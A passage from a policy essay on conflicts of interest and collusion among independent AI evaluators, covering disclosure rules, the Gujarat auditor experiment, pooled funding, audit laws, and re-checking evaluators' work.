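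The family objection depends on who counts as family. Bak-Coleman's discussion of the rule on shares mentions spouses, their equivalents and dependants, whereas Kalkar and colleagues describe it as covering immediate family. On the narrower reading, Ann's shares would not keep Andy off the evaluation. Friends and former colleagues fall under the general duty to disclose. A precise rule about friends is hard to write, but the forum could ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether an evaluator shares a home with one of the developer's employees or has recently written a paper with one.

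Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of getting access again. A question about it would be useless, because nearly every evaluator would have to answer "yes". The solution has to bind the developer, for example by taking away its power to decide which evaluators get access again.

His last objection is that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The ban on control applies to the developer, so it does not cover a rich shareholder. Evaluators could ask their largest donors to declare such stakes. This would miss money that reaches an evaluator through another organisation, unless the intermediary also had to name its donors.

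People involved with the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1. His second post compares it unfavourably with the conflict-of-interest policy of the main committee of medical journal editors, which is about a page long. The comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access and methods. Adding a few questions to AEF-1 would meet most of his objections with very little extra work, but the answers would be further disclosures, which readers may ignore or misjudge.

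### Ties between evaluators

AEF-1 has a more basic gap for logrolling, because it doesn't cover evaluators' comments on each other's work. Its rules on control, shares and employment concern ties to AI companies, and its general duty to disclose covers conflicts relevant to "the evaluation", meaning the evaluation of an AI system. If the hypothetical evaluator Alder tests a developer's model, its friendship with another evaluator, Birch, usually doesn't matter. The friendship does matter when Alder comments on Birch's report, but AEF-1 doesn't require Alder to disclose it then, because Alder isn't evaluating an AI system.

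The members' own published rules have a similar focus. SecureBio's principles do not mention ties to other evaluators. METR says its conflict-of-interest policy is meant to make its "assessments of companies" accurate and impartial, and Apollo's rules cover organisations it evaluates. METR's test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less after full disclosure. This test would work just as well for a review of another evaluator if METR applied it there.

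Some writers of audit rules have at least considered collusion between evaluators. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) lists "Anti-Collusion" as a separate heading from "Independence". The forum could start with a much smaller rule that requires anyone who publicly judges another evaluator's work to say whether they have worked with that evaluator, shared a major funder with it, or received public praise from it in the past four years. They would also have to say whether they had read the whole report.

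This rule would not reduce anyone's access and would take very little time, and Alder's staff might hesitate to call a report excellent if they had to admit they had read only the summary. But it would not stop Alder from keeping quiet when Birch makes a mistake. It might even encourage silence, because an evaluator who says nothing has no form to fill in. Friends would rather not give some criticism, so somebody has to ask for it and pay for it.

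### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on rules that go beyond disclosure comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these reports were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney emissions, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Even if the auditors were right about every plant they reported as over the limit, a clean report raised the chance that a plant complied from 41 per cent to only about 44 per cent (41/93).

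The researchers and the regulator ran an experiment with 473 plants over two years. They left about half under the old system and changed several things for the rest:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
2. They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
3. They sent a second team to measure a random sample of the same chimneys and outlets again.
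4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the false reports resulted mostly from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest auditors.

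The researchers made all the changes at once, so they could not say how much each one contributed. The experiment also concerned auditors' dependence on clients, not favours between auditors. But it shows that this dependence can destroy almost all the value of an audit, and that better rules can restore much of that value without replacing the auditors.

AI evaluation would be harder to reform in this way. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would hide its intentions. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors who could do the same job. If only two or three organisations can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing one at random leaves the developer with little uncertainty about who will do the evaluation.

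### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI similar to the one in Gujarat. They compare the present arrangement in AI with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top rating. Under the proposal, the law would make AI companies pay into a fund in advance. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan that set out the question, their methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would choose among the qualified bidders, by rotation or competition. The company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay for completed stages of the work, whatever the evaluator found.

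Rules could also let an evaluator report that it had insufficient evidence, so that a company could not get a passing verdict by withholding information. Apollo did something similar without such a rule when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A rule would make that choice easier for an evaluator that is less confident or closer to the developer.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help to fund them and assign them to companies. The main difference from Gujarat, where factories could not opt out, is that companies would choose whether to pay the fee. A developer that expected a harsh report could presumably stay out. Voluntary funding also runs out, and Kalkar and colleagues give the example of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable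 trust for the board, enough for about six years, and the board still depends on Meta to add more.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues rely more on restricting the relationship between a company and its auditor. They want compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. The waiting period would have dealt with several of Bak-Coleman's cases, but it would also temporarily keep people with recent experience of a company's systems off the audits where they would be most useful.

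The international ethics code for accountants also limits how much of a firm's income can come from one client. A firm needs extra safeguards if a publicly traded audit client provides more than 15 per cent of its fees for two years in a row, and it normally has to resign if this continues for five years. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15 per cent. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, and an evaluator with four equal clients would get 25 per cent of its fees from each. For now, a pooled fund or donations would be more practical than a cap.

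These proposals mainly address dependence on developers. A fund would remove the developer's control over the evaluator's income, and assignment would remove its control over who gets invited back. Neither would make evaluators less dependent on each other. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes about a finding to a panel of one or more evaluators who had no part in the original work, but the panel's members might later need a colleague to uphold one of their own findings. Logrolling could then make evaluators too hard on developers, since upholding a criticism would be a favour to the critic.

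The committee that assigns the work could have the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues would make its members declare conflicts and step aside where necessary. They also say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff, so a strict rule could leave few people who understood the bids and were free to vote on them.

The reformers have interests too. Two of the paper's four authors belong to Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI, and the paper argues for funding a wider range of evaluations than developers now invite. Brundage leads AVERI, which promotes auditing. As with the forum's letter, their agreement that evaluation needs more money is weak evidence that it does.

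### Audit laws

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported for CalMatters that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The American laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues describe vary considerably in how much they require.

| Law or bill | Status | Main requirement |
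|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, July 2026 | Large developers must undergo a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, September 2026 | Evaluators can seek official recognition, but no company has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, May 2026 | The state can approve up to five evaluators for a voluntary pilot scheme |
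| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced, July 2026 | The largest developers would undergo an assessment by a licensed evaluator every six months |

Illinois comes closest to solving the problem of access, because large developers there will have to give an auditor access from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the leading AI companies. But Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that would choose the auditor. If the developer chooses, an auditor that writes a harsh report could lose the next year's work to a more lenient auditor. The old accounting firms were in the same position, as were the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment.

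In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification. It also makes a favourable verdict more valuable, so it is more important that the company has no influence over who gives it.

A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without fearing a lawsuit from a much richer company, but the bill would also shield it from people who had relied on its careless work. This protection seems reasonable only if someone else checks for carelessness.

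Kalkar and colleagues' summary includes no provisions on ties between evaluators. Demand for audits will probably grow faster than the number of people who can do them, at least at first. A registry or licence also gives evaluators a new occasion to vouch for each other, since officials who know little about AI will be tempted to ask existing evaluators who else is competent.

### Checking the evaluators' work

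Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body might work. It would re-examine a random sample of evaluations, the most important ones, and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

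Random checks can be effective even if they are infrequent. Suppose an evaluator softens its findings in ten assessments, and an inspector has a one-in-five chance of re-examining each. Ten is about as many assessments as METR has recently listed in a year. If the inspector always notices the softening, the chance of catching the evaluator at least once is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the inspector notices only half the time, the chance is still about 65 per cent.

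This is one of the few remedies that would work against both problems. An inspector can find a mistake without knowing whether the evaluator went easy on a developer to keep its access or overlooked a colleague's mistake out of friendship. Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside part of their fund for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies that paid nor the original evaluator could veto. If Alder repeats Birch's tests as a routine assignment, Birch has less reason to take it personally, and Alder has to produce a written record.

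Evaluators would have to publish enough detail for others to repeat their work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency by default, partly so that other evaluators can do this where feasible.

It would be better still if someone other than a friend repeated the tests. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, has one committee for research and another for reviewing it, and both work independently of each other and of the sponsors. AI evaluators could copy this by recruiting reviewers from fields such as aviation safety or forensic science. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers'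 employees and warn of an intellectual monoculture. Outsiders would be less likely to share the insiders' assumptions, though they would need time and help to learn the subject.

Forensic laboratories also use proficiency tests, in which an examiner analyses a sample whose correct answer the organisers know. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such tests into evaluators' ordinary work, so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. An organiser could, for example, give several evaluators a safety argument with a planted error. This would measure leniency and competence directly, which disclosure cannot do. But an embedded evaluator would be hard to fool, because they could ask nearby staff about the model.

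Rotating evaluators is a cheaper way to get a second look. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest it in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) as a way to reduce familiarity and capture when an evaluator works with the same developer repeatedly. A new evaluator would also inherit its predecessor's conclusions and might find mistakes in them. But each change loses some of the previous team's knowledge of the developer's systems, and if the evaluators expected to keep succeeding one another, each would have a reason to go easy on the last one's work.

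Inspectors who check the evaluators also need access to the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, according to how little the auditor has to take on trust. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and say that the top two are not yet feasible. An inspector who saw only the evaluator's files would have to trust the developer at least as much as the evaluator did. To take less on trust, the inspector would need to see the developer's own records, and developers already worry about how many outsiders can read them. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures such as company-managed devices, activity logs and staff vetting. These would make a second team easier for a developer to accept, but they would also let the developer watch what the inspectors looked at. The contract would therefore have to limit the developer's control over the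 inspectors' notes and records, as Charnock and colleagues already recommend for evaluators.
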